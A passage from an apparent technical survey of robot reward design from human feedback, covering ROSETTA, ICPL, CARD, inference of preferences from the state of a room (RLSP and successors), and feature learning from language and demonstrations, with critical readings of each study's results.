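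A longer exchange shows how interaction history can mislead the system. The original task was to push a ball to a target. When someone asked the robot to push it as far right as possible, the system correctly replaced the old goal. The person then asked for "the best spinning motion it can do". The new task sentence mentioned spinning, but it also brought back the dropped goal position. Their third comment suggested using the gripper to rotate the ball, and the system again aimed for the old goal. In their fourth comment, they had to say explicitly that they no longer wanted the ball to go there. Their satisfaction scores were 87.5, 75, 50 and 100, where 50 is neutral. The old goal probably came back from the original task, so in this case more history made the request harder to interpret.

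### How people rated the results

The main study collected 116 preferences in 35 sequences across five simulated environments. Two environments used direct control of an arm and contained a ball with either two bins or a target. Each had ten sequences of four requests. The other three used ready-made skills for picking, placing and pushing, and each had five sequences of two or three requests. One contained three coloured cubes, another contained balls and fruit with two bins, and the third contained an apple and a soup can with a drawer.

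The requests came from five paid annotators recruited through the freelance site Upwork. Each sequence of requests came from one annotator, who watched a video a few seconds long, made a request, rated the result and then made the next request. Annotators could phrase requests as they liked, with some limits on what they could ask for.

After 86% of the requests, the annotator was more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one. The average success rate was 87%. Both figures held up fairly well as the sequences went on:

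| Request in the sequence | Average success rate | Annotator more satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 90% |
| Second | 89.4% | 80% |
| Third | 94.4% | 80% |
| Fourth | 78.1% | 89.5% |

These rows average out almost exactly to the results for the two direct-control environments, so each seems to cover only about 20 requests. One person's answer would then move the last column by 5 points, so the rise at the fourth request means very little. The table does suggest that satisfaction didn't fall sharply after several changes of mind, as it might have if the system had lost track of earlier requests.

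The 86% is also easier to reach than it sounds. Each person judged whether the new video was better than the old one, having just asked for something the old one lacked. They also chose their favourite from several trained versions before rating it. The sample is small, although having people judge their own requests is the right test for a system meant to adapt to individuals.

Roboticists separately rated how well the rewritten requests matched the originals. They gave an average of 95.7 out of 100 in the direct-control environments and 80 in the others. On a real robot arm, policies for four pairs of requests about cubes succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first request and 80% after the second.

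### The comparison with Eureka and Text2Reward

Srivastava and colleagues also ran Eureka and Text2Reward on people's requests as baselines. They classed requests as *corrective* if they asked for better performance on the same task, and as *preferential* if they added to the task or changed it. The three systems performed similarly on corrective requests, but ROSETTA was clearly ahead on preferential ones. Its overall gain in satisfaction over the baselines was 33%.

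According to the project page, Srivastava and colleagues used 30 additional, deliberately difficult requests for this comparison. They report that 80% of preferences changed the task and 25% were corrective. The percentages overlap because a single comment can do both. They describe the baselines as performing "as well or better" on corrective requests.

We would expect this pattern if systems need earlier requests and observed behaviour. If someone only wants the same task done better, the old reward function is nearly right, and a system can succeed with slight edits. But if they want a different task and describe it in five words, the system has to work out which parts of the old function to keep.

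But the comparison didn't run the baselines as they are normally used. Each system started from the simulator's original reward and had one round to respond, whereas Text2Reward's own experiments use three rounds per task. ROSETTA writes about seven versions of a reward function and trains three, far fewer than Eureka's usual search. Text2Reward and Eureka were both built to approach a fixed goal gradually. One round is a reasonable test for people who expect their next request to work the first time, but it doesn't show what would happen if they repeated the request.

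The baselines were also prompted only for a new reward function, while ROSETTA could rewrite both the reward function and the function that defines success. Srivastava and colleagues write on the project page that, for measured success, the baselines were "explicitly unable to change task requirements". The baselines' low success rates on changed tasks were therefore partly a result of the set-up. Satisfaction is a fairer measure because people rated only what they saw.

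ROSETTA's advantage is also hard to attribute to history. Both baselines received the old reward function and the person's comment, so they had some of that history too. ROSETTA added an account of the last run, but it also added a staged plan, a checklist and the freedom to redefine success. Every system started from the original reward and had one round, so a long series of earlier requests can't explain the difference. Removing the grounding module tests the role of history more directly, and it did lower satisfaction on requests that depend on context.

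### Choosing the best and worst video: ICPL

People don't have to say anything to leave a useful record. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, short for In-Context Preference Learning, had people choose between videos and gave the results to a language model. The system begins like Eureka, with a task description and basic environment code. It then repeats these steps for five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes six reward functions that run without errors.
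2. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each one, and the system makes a video of each policy.
3. A person picks the best video and the worst.
4. The two reward functions behind those videos go into the next prompt, marked as the good and bad examples.

The prompt also contains a *reward trace* for these functions, which lists the values each part of the reward took during training. The prompt includes the traces of the winners from earlier rounds too, and a second language model describes how each winner differed from the one before. The instructions tell the model to build on the good example and avoid the bad one.

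In each round, picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall best from the five winners takes four more, bringing the total to 49. Older methods, which learn a reward model from scratch with a Bradley-Terry-style formula, can need thousands of comparisons.

Yu, Tan and colleagues first tested the system on nine simulated tasks with an artificial judge, which picked the best and worst policies by their true task score. The language model never received the score. On the two easiest tasks, every method did equally well. The table shows four of the other seven tasks, with the best result from any of three older methods using up to 15,000 comparisons.

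| Task | Older methods | ICPL, 49 comparisons | Eureka, given the true score | 30 reward functions, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 9.36 | 12.04 | 10.86 | 9.35 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 9.23 | 9.06 | 8.31 |
| Shadow robotic hand turning an object | 0.32 | 13.23 | 11.53 | 9.48 |
| Allegro robotic hand turning an object | 0.28 | 25.03 | 25.25 | 23.88 |

Yu, Tan and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces the number of comparisons at least 30-fold. It also performed about as well as Eureka without receiving a score, which partly answers the objection that automatic search needs someone to define success in code first. However, the artificial judge made this easier because it chose, without error, by the same score that was later used to compare ICPL with Eureka.

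The last column supports the opposing view. With only the task description and environment code, GPT-4 came close to ICPL on some tasks and far exceeded the older methods on both hand tasks. Most of the advantage over those methods therefore came from the language model and the code, and the record of choices added less. The scores are also the best of five repeated experiments, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

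The gain was smaller still with real people. When five volunteers judged five of the tasks, final scores averaged 18.4% higher than without feedback, compared with 27.4% for the artificial judge. Much of the volunteers' gain came from a quadcopter task, which improved by 55.4%. Without it, the average falls to about 9%. The gains for the humanoid and the Allegro hand were about 1%.

It is also unclear which parts of the record help. Leaving out the reward traces lowered the score on several tasks. But a version that also left out the bad examples and the descriptions of differences did about as well as the full system with the ant and slightly better with both robot hands, though it did worse with the humanoid and much worse at opening a cabinet. The results vary so much between runs that these differences are hard to interpret.

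The best evidence for learning from choices comes from a task without a score, making a humanoid jump like a real person. The reward functions often produced a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raised one leg and pushed off with the other. This gets it off the ground, so a simple measure of height would have selected it. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a video in which the humanoid seemed to try to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2025), reports that 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

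The volunteer's choice conveyed a preference that would have been hard to put into words or code, but it didn't explain it, and the system had no way to ask why. Yu, Tan and colleagues suggest letting people give reasons in future versions. They also left out a task in which a robotic dog follows random commands about its speed and direction, because people couldn't tell whether it was obeying from the video, which didn't show the state variables needed to judge this.

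### Comparing successful and failed runs: CARD

CARD gives the language model a much more detailed record of behaviour and involves no person. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, divide the work between a Coder, which uses GPT-4 to write the reward function, and an Evaluator, which is an ordinary program. The Coder starts with a description of the environment in Python classes, adapted from the one in Text2Reward. After training, the Evaluator sends the Coder two plain-text reports. One covers training, including the success rate and the value of each part of the reward over time. The other lists states and rewards at regular intervals from the runs with the highest and lowest total reward.

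With these reports, the Coder can find out why a reward failed. For example, the step-by-step values would show if a run received a lot of reward for hovering near the object without ever grasping it, which a final success rate of zero would not reveal.

The Evaluator also keeps old runs and uses them to check new reward functions before training. Some of these runs completed the task and others didn't, so a good reward function should score the successful ones higher. CARD calls a function *order-preserving* if even the lowest-scoring success beats the highest-scoring failure:

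min over successes of (1/|τ|) Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) > max over failures of (1/|τ|) Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here |τ| is the number of steps in a run, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the average per step because successful runs usually end early. In an invented example without discounting, a success that earns 0.9 per step for 40 steps totals 36, and a failure that earns 0.3 per step for 200 steps totals 60. Comparing totals would rank the failure higher, even though the success averages three times as much per step.

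CARD accepts a function if it ranks a large enough share of the runs correctly. If not, the Evaluator skips training and sends the Coder the share of wrong rankings and one pair of runs as an example. The Coder keeps the whole conversation, including its earlier code and all the feedback, so it can detect when a change has made things worse.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robotic manipulation tasks, six from each of two benchmarks. Its policies matched or beat those trained with expert rewards on ten tasks, and were clearly better on three of the ten. CARD matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and the fixed-term method of *Language to Rewards* on all 12. It needed two rounds of improvement with one query each, far fewer than Eureka.

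This is good evidence that records of behaviour help a language model write rewards that work, but it doesn't bear on interpretation. CARD calls its rankings "preferences", but they are based on whether the simulator recorded a run as a success. The stored runs are useful only while the goal stays the same. If the person with the two bins changed their mind and wanted the right bin, every run that had ended in the left bin would still count as a success, and the check would reject a correct reward.

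### Words, behaviour, code and choices

The term "interaction history" covers records that contain quite different information, and the three systems use different parts of it.

| Record | ROSETTA | ICPL | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past words | Earlier requests, mostly condensed into the task sentence | None after the task description | None after the task description |
| Past behaviour | Images and coordinates from the latest run | Values of each part of the reward during training | Training statistics, plus states and rewards from individual runs |
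| Past reward code | The current function | The latest good and bad functions, with changes between earlier winners | Every version, kept in the conversation |
| Past choices | The favourite video, which determines the function that carries over | The best and worst video in each round | None; the simulator reports which runs succeeded |

A person's words and choices are direct evidence of what they want, and the observed behaviour shows what they were reacting to. The reward code records how the system interpreted those words and choices, and that interpretation may have been wrong.

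If someone picks the slower of two runs by a robot arm, and that run also stayed further from a cup, they might care about speed or about distance. The comment "I like that it's slower" would show that they care about speed without specifying one, and the recorded run would show how fast the arm moved.

A system that reads the environment's source file already has a record of earlier requests, because the file includes the current reward function. ROSETTA relies on this record. However, the code can also pass on old mistakes, as one of ROSETTA's reward functions did with an error in a target position.

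Even correct code can be a poor record of what the person saw. Suppose the speed limit was set to 0.02 after the "way too fast" complaint, the arm learned to move at 0.012, and the person then asked for "a bit faster than that". A system with only the code might raise the limit to 0.025, and the arm could keep moving at 0.012. With a record of the run, the system could work from 0.012, the speed the person meant.

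## The case that the state of the world reveals preferences

A robot has no earlier requests or recorded runs to learn from until someone starts using it. By then, people have usually lived or worked in the room for a long time and arranged it partly to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot can therefore learn something about the occupants' preferences from the state of the room, before anyone gives it feedback.

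In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs over a vase. She doesn't mention the vase, and a reward function that only counts reaching the door gives no penalty for breaking it. But Alice has been walking around this room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

People easily forget to state preferences such as keeping a vase intact, because the room already satisfies them. Listing everything a robot shouldn't break, spill or move would also take too long. In the case for environment code, a variable such as the vase's condition matters because a reward function can use it. Here, the variable's current value is also evidence about which reward function is right.

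### The evidence from an intact vase

In an invented example, a robot starts out thinking there is a 0.5 chance that the resident cares about vases. A vase survives with probability 0.95 if they care and 0.5 if they don't. The robot sees one intact vase, and Bayes' rule gives

P(cares | intact) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

If three vases faced independent risks and all are intact, the survival probabilities become 0.95³ and 0.5³, and the belief rises to about 0.87. Three vases on one small table would be weaker evidence, because a habit of walking around the table could have protected all three.

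Each intact vase multiplies the odds that the resident cares by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each broken one multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Three intact vases and one broken one would therefore lower the belief to about 0.41.

### Summing over possible pasts

Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), calculates such probabilities from a model of the room and of Alice. The robot arrives at time 0 and observes the state s₀. Alice has been acting for T steps, starting from the state s₋T. If her reward has weights w, the probability that she would leave the room in state s₀ is

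P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, w) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum covers every past that ends in s₀, and the product covers the steps of each past, from t = −T to t = −1.

- P(s₋T) is the probability that the room started in that state.
- π(aₜ | sₜ, w) is the probability that Alice takes action aₜ in state sₜ if w describes what she wants.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that this action leads to the next state. These transition probabilities are also called the *dynamics*.

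The reward for a state s is w · φ(s), a linear function of the state's features φ(s). The model of Alice resembles the Bradley-Terry model in that she takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking it.

The numbers in the vase example could come from the following model. Suppose Alice crosses the room once and can take either of two equally long routes, one of which runs over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, so it survives with probability 0.5. If breaking it would reduce her reward by 2.94 units, it survives with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.94)), or about 0.95. But if the route over the vase is also a detour that reduces her reward by another 5 units, the vase survives more than 99% of the time whether she cares or not. Seeing it intact then raises the probability that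 she cares about it only from 0.5 to 0.502.

RLSP searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely, with a prior that favours small weights. It improves its guess in steps, using the gradient

∇ ln P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | s₀, w) × ∇ ln P(past | w)

For each possible past, the last term gives the change in w that would make Alice's actions more likely. RLSP averages these changes, weighting each by how probable its past is given s₀ and the current w. The calculation for a single past is the usual one for learning a reward from a demonstration, so RLSP in effect learns from inferred demonstrations.

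### Results in small gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot added the inferred reward to a specified one, which usually left out something Alice wanted. One of the three baselines used only the specified reward. Another penalised any change from the features of s₀. The third, *relative reachability*, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

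| World and desired behaviour | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no specified reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power the train with a battery, as specified | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
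| Power the train when the reward mentions only the door | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The penalty for change led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same position. In the battery world, Alice had used one of two batteries and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, while both penalties treated using another battery as a side effect to avoid. RLSP also inferred that she disliked batteries, since the two preferences are hard to tell apart from a single state.

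The last row is the detour case from the vase example. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so RLSP gave it almost no weight, and the robot broke it. With less information about the past, RLSP treated every starting state as equally likely. Its inference then also covered pasts in which Alice would have had to avoid the vase, so the robot avoided it too.

The researchers designed these worlds to show the method's properties, and they tuned the balance between the two rewards for every method. The results show that the inference can work, but provide little evidence about how clear the clues would be in a real home.

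RLSP also requires an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, many goals could explain her few actions. If it is too long, RLSP still infers what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates her interest in apples, because someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. In these tests, a robot using a wrong estimate did at worst about as well as one using the specified reward alone.

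A harder problem is that the inferred reward usually favours leaving the room as it is, whereas people give a robot tasks because they want something to change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the task reward, but they suggest two alternatives: separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was careful to preserve, or having the robot ask her about conflicts. They also question whether a robot should act on inferred tasks at all, since it might pick apples when Alice had asked for something else.

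### Learned models and continuous control

RLSP considers every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and it needs known dynamics and hand-written features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended it to simulated bodies with continuous movement. Their version, Deep RLSP, samples pasts by starting at the observed state and working backwards. One neural network guesses the last action, and another guesses the state before it. The method then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using a policy trained on the current reward, and updates the weights according to

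average features of backward runs − average features of forward runs

For example, if the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward runs break it. The backward runs start from an intact vase, so the difference between the two sets of runs increases the reward for keeping it intact.

Another network learns the features from separate data, because a single state isn't enough to determine them. A network trained to learn both features and reward from s₀ might give a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to everything else. The forward runs still need a simulator. When Lindner and colleagues replaced it with a learned model, the behaviour didn't transfer to the real simulation.

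In the main tests, the observed states came from a policy trained on the true reward, so there was no human resident. The table gives average scores over three runs. The simpler method ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble the observed ones.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Simpler method, 1 state | Simpler method, 10 states |
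|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 |
| "Cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 |
| "Cheetah" running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 3,103 |

Learning this much from one state is impressive, but simulating the past often didn't help. The simpler method was far better at running backwards, probably because the state includes speeds as well as positions, so a state from the middle of a run already describes running well. The state of a room at rest contains much less information about movement.

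Simulating the past was more useful for unusual skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, whereas the simpler method produced nothing like it. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match jumping well. However, new policies trained on the inferred rewards for these skills made the cheetah jump erratically or do forward flips. This is a serious weakness for reward design, which depends on a reward function that still works after thorough training.

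The method also simulated at most ten steps into the past, and the history of a furnished room is much longer than that. When Lindner and colleagues tried up to 30 steps, errors in the backward model accumulated and the results got worse.

### Snapshots and household shelves

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to guess T by considering pasts of any length and assuming that the snapshot could come from any moment along the way. The method needs about ten samples per possible goal, compared with over 300,000 in earlier work on a small gridworld. Its inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. In one puzzle, participants saw letter blocks that someone had abandoned during a fire alarm and judged which ones that person had touched. The results suggest that people make similar inferences, but the puzzles had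 clear goals and simple rules.

Real scenes are harder because many different events could have produced them. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) calls the problem of inferring recent events from their aftermath "extremely ill-posed", and uses fading heat and ultraviolet traces of touch to narrow the possibilities.

A robot that tidies shelves may be able to look for patterns in the arrangement without reconstructing the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects, then tested whether models could place objects the way each person had. A model that used only the current scene placed 37% of objects correctly, or 31% with an unfamiliar type of furniture. The best model, which also used five earlier arrangements, reached 59%.

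That model was built on GPT-4, so some of its advantage probably came from common knowledge. Another GPT-4 model, which used one earlier arrangement and ignored the current scene, reached 44%. On crowded shelves, the model that used only the current scene made about as few errors as the one that used an earlier arrangement. A full shelf therefore seems to contain useful evidence that an empty one lacks. But several of the study's 108 human raters wrote that the person's preferences were unclear from some arrangements.

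The same arrangement can have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) distinguishes spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Someone might keep mugs beside the kettle because they use the two together or because both are for hot drinks. The reason may affect where a robot should put a cocoa tin.

An arrangement may also contain mistakes. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, deliberately misplaced one of five or two of ten objects in their test scenes. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points for any of three methods. The small change is mildly reassuring, but a language model had generated the scenes, and all three methods could also learn from five earlier arrangements without added errors. Accuracy was only 24% to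 37% before the mistakes were added.

A mess that someone dislikes but hasn't had time to clear up is harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room. A model that assumes he acts roughly in line with his preferences could infer that he doesn't mind the mess, unless it also accounts for everything else he had to do.

Their method also assumes a single resident, but the arrangement of a shared kitchen may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen alone. Knowing who owns what might help, and *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that learn ownership by identifying people and the objects they carry.

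### The state as an implicit choice

In *reward-rational choice*, the framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats human behaviour as a choice among options, the state of a room is one kind of feedback. The options are all the states in which people could have left it. The grounding function links each state to the human trajectories that end there, treating them as equally likely. The probability of a state s is then

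P(s | r) = exp(β × R̄(s)) / Σ exp(β × R̄(s′))

Here R̄(s) is the average reward of the trajectories that end in s, and the sum covers every possible state s′.

Jeon and colleagues' version differs slightly from RLSP, which adds up the probabilities of the pasts instead of averaging their rewards. Suppose two pasts lead to state A, with rewards of 2 and −2, and two lead to state B, both with a reward of 0. With β at 1 and no randomness in the world, RLSP makes A almost four times as likely as B, because exp(2) + exp(−2) is about 7.5 and exp(0) + exp(0) is 2. The average rewards are equal, so Jeon and colleagues' version makes A and B equally likely. RLSP's result seems more realistic here, since someone who wanted to reach A would usually take the better route.

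The common framework lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence. If each piece is independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply. In the vase example, one intact vase gives odds of 1.9 to 1 that the resident cares. If the resident then pushes the robot's arm away from the vase, and a person who cares is four times as likely to do this as one who doesn't, the odds rise to 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. The state can provide a starting belief without any effort from the person, and later feedback can strengthen or overturn it.

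Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can be wrong about which options a person had, since it never sees them. For example, if it assumes that Alice could have moved a heavy wardrobe, it may wrongly conclude that she likes having the wardrobe in front of the window.

### Which preferences leave traces

A scene contains evidence of a preference if people without that preference would have left the scene looking different, and the state description includes that difference.

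| Preference | Evidence in the scene |
|---|---|
| Keep a vase beside a busy path intact | Good, since a careless person would probably have broken it |
| Keep snacks together | Good on a full shelf, none on an empty one |
| Keep a vase in an unused corner intact | Almost none |
| Stay off the carpet | Some, if the carpet would show wear and the state includes it |
| Have oxygen to breathe | None, since people didn't put it there |
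| Have a tidy room, but no time to clean it | Misleading |
| Have the robot arm move slowly | None once the arm is at rest |
| Have something done for the first time | Usually none |

Shah and colleagues point out that oxygen is in the atmosphere in spite of human action, so its presence need not reflect what people want. Whether a carpet reveals a preference depends on what the state description includes. In Shah and colleagues' gridworld, walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the final state is the same whether or not Alice likes carpets. Jeon and colleagues imagine a pristine carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

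For the arm with the two bins, six balls already in the left bin would be some evidence that the next one belongs there too. They wouldn't show whether the person wants the arm to move more slowly or pause above the ball first, because the balls end up in the same place either way. If the person decides to start using the right bin today, the six balls would be evidence for the wrong bin.

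## The case that people must supply what the state description lacks

A robot can learn from a tidy room or a recorded run only through the variables in its state description. If no variable captures what a person cares about, observing more rooms or runs won't reveal it. The information then has to come from somewhere else, usually a person.

### Why comparisons can't teach a missing feature

Take the wet gripper and the cup again. Suppose a designer describes each run by three features, and the simulator has no variable for wetness:

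| Run | Ball in left bin | Average speed (m/s) | Closest distance to cup (m) | Gripper wet (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |

A and B have the same feature values, so every reward function built on these features, even a large neural network, gives them the same reward. Under each of these functions, the person has a one-half chance of preferring B to A. When the person picks B because A left water on the cup, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability of every candidate reward function by one half. This factor cancels when the robot rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so the robot's beliefs don't change, no matter how many such choices the person makes.

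Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines them. Using the raw state instead of hand-picked features helps only if the raw state differs between A and B.

Comparing A with C teaches the robot the wrong lesson. The person prefers C, and the only recorded difference is the distance to the cup, so the robot learns to stay away from the cup even when its gripper is dry. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes both outcomes for a robot that had no feature for its distance from a person. Some demonstrations fitted none of the available rewards well, so the robot had reason for low confidence. Others could be mistaken for demonstrations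 about a laptop, because the distances to the laptop and to the person were correlated.

A fourth feature that equals 1 when a wet gripper touches the cup and 0 otherwise would fix the problem. A and B would then differ, and a weight of −3 on this feature would make the chance of preferring B about 0.95. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) defines a measure called teaching risk, which is high when behaviour that looks ideal under the learner's features can be poor under the teacher's. If the risk is small, a learner that matches the teacher's demonstrations is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible. In the paper's algorithm, the teacher explains the most useful missing features and then demonstrates the task.

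Often the state contains the necessary information, but the designer left out the feature. A person can then teach it by hand, without having to assign any numbers. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the person gives *feature traces* by moving the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A trace of 20 states provides 190 ordered pairs, from which a neural network learns a feature that decreases along the trace. In a simulated study, non-experts taught useful features this way, though the benefit for the final reward was less clear when their traces were noisy.

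Nobody could teach wetness with such a trace. A gripper drying in one spot is in the same recorded state from start to finish.

### Inferring a preference from a change in behaviour

People can also reveal an unstated preference by doing the same task differently in two places. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA; Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person steering a four-legged Spot robot to throw away a can. The person steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction is the same both times, so something unstated must explain the detour.

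PLGA works as follows:

1. It looks for two demonstrations that differ by more than a set amount, although the instruction alone would make the same features relevant in both.
2. It gives GPT-4 the instruction and a description of the two starting scenes, along with the fact that the person's behaviour changed. GPT-4 lists preferences that might explain the change and gives each a probability.
3. If one preference stands out, the system uses it. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, it asks the person.
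4. GPT-4 then picks the features of the scene that matter given this preference, and the robot learns from a version of the scene that contains only those.

The robot learned to avoid a laptop after seeing only the drill, presumably because GPT-4 had inferred a preference like "avoid electronics". PLGA's final step trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, so it doesn't produce a reward function, though Peng, Bobu and colleagues suggest using the same idea for rewards. GPT-4 isn't told how the behaviour changed, so it could infer that the person avoids drills, but not how much room to leave.

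In simulated tests of nine preferences that most people would share, such as picking a ripe tomato or sweeping food around a hot stove, PLGA tended to do better than a version that relied on the instruction alone. The difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine. Each result came from five test scenes, so this is weak evidence either way.

A second test used personal preferences, such as a favourite food or a preferred dish. GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread here, which is the signal to ask the person. Asking the 12 participants led to better policies than any method that didn't ask. The best of those methods ignored unstated preferences altogether, so letting GPT-4 guess them apparently didn't help. Participants also found that stating a preference took much less effort than picking the relevant features from a list.

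### Proposing features and fitting weights

ALGAE, from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, does build a reward function. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats a loop:

1. Fit the feature weights to the person's demonstrations, assuming that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(reward).
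2. Find the trajectory that scores highest under this reward.
3. If it is close enough to the demonstration, stop.
4. Otherwise, show GPT-4o both trajectories and ask for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o then writes code for the feature, which joins the list.

In one task, a robot arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop. If the reward includes only the distance to the goal, the best trajectory runs straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. GPT-4o can compare the two trajectories and suggest adding the distance to the laptop as a feature. The next round of fitting then determines how much that feature matters.

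The next table shows results for this arm when the goal was in a new location. A score of 1 means the trajectory was the best possible under the person's true reward, and 0 means it was the worst.

| What mattered | ALGAE | Language model chooses features and weights | Reward learned from the full state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not passing over the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
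| Staying low over the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Keeping away from the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The full state has 97 numbers, including everything needed for all four preferences, yet learning a reward directly from it did no better than choosing at random. With so many variables and so few demonstrations, too many reward functions fit the data. The state must contain the relevant information, but that isn't enough for learning to succeed.

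Two things make ALGAE look better than it is. In step 3 of the experiments, Peng, Li and colleagues compared the trajectories using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. They say a person should ideally make this comparison. They also accept that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

### Correcting features in words

A demonstration shows ALGAE that something is missing, but GPT-4o has to guess what. A person could simply say it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which calls its method FLEX, uses corrections in ordinary language to choose the features and demonstrations to set the weights. After each correction, GPT-4o can make three kinds of edit:

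- *Add* a missing feature, such as distance to the laptop after "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"
- *Generalize* a feature that is too narrow, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
- *Mask*, or remove, a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance to a bowl.

The first tests of FLEX used small simulated grids, with seven scenarios that each needed a different mix of edits. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on all seven, on the same kind of scale as above. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when the task required nothing else, but 0.59 when a feature had to become more general and 0.69 when all three edits were necessary. When GPT-4o rewrote the whole feature list at once, its scores varied from 0.64 to 0.99. In separate tests, FLEX's individual edits were wrong 4% to 9% of the time.

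In a longer test, a robot arm carries coffee through five scenes, and a person gives feedback after each. In the fourth scene, a phone lies so close to the laptop that they overlap. The robot has a feature for the laptop and none for the phone, but it avoids both because they are in the same place. The person sees nothing wrong and says "Good". In the fifth scene, the laptop is gone, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. A missing feature can thus stay hidden as long as it varies with something the robot does measure, and the person's approval can't expose it.

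Twelve people then tried the system with a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they meant and for leaving other behaviour alone. But the researchers had given them the preference to teach and shown them the ideal trajectory, so the study provides little evidence of how well people can put their own preferences into words.

FLEX also uses only part of what people say. Someone who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" is asking for a larger weight on a feature the robot already has. FLEX takes only features from language, so the new weight would have to come from another demonstration.

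### Giving reasons for a choice

The reason for a choice can help even when no feature is missing. Suppose a person is teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red one. A reward model could fit these choices using colour alone, and then score a small red box above a large blue one.

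ReCouPLe, from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, asks for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another, ψ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a third list, φ, and the reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

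φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

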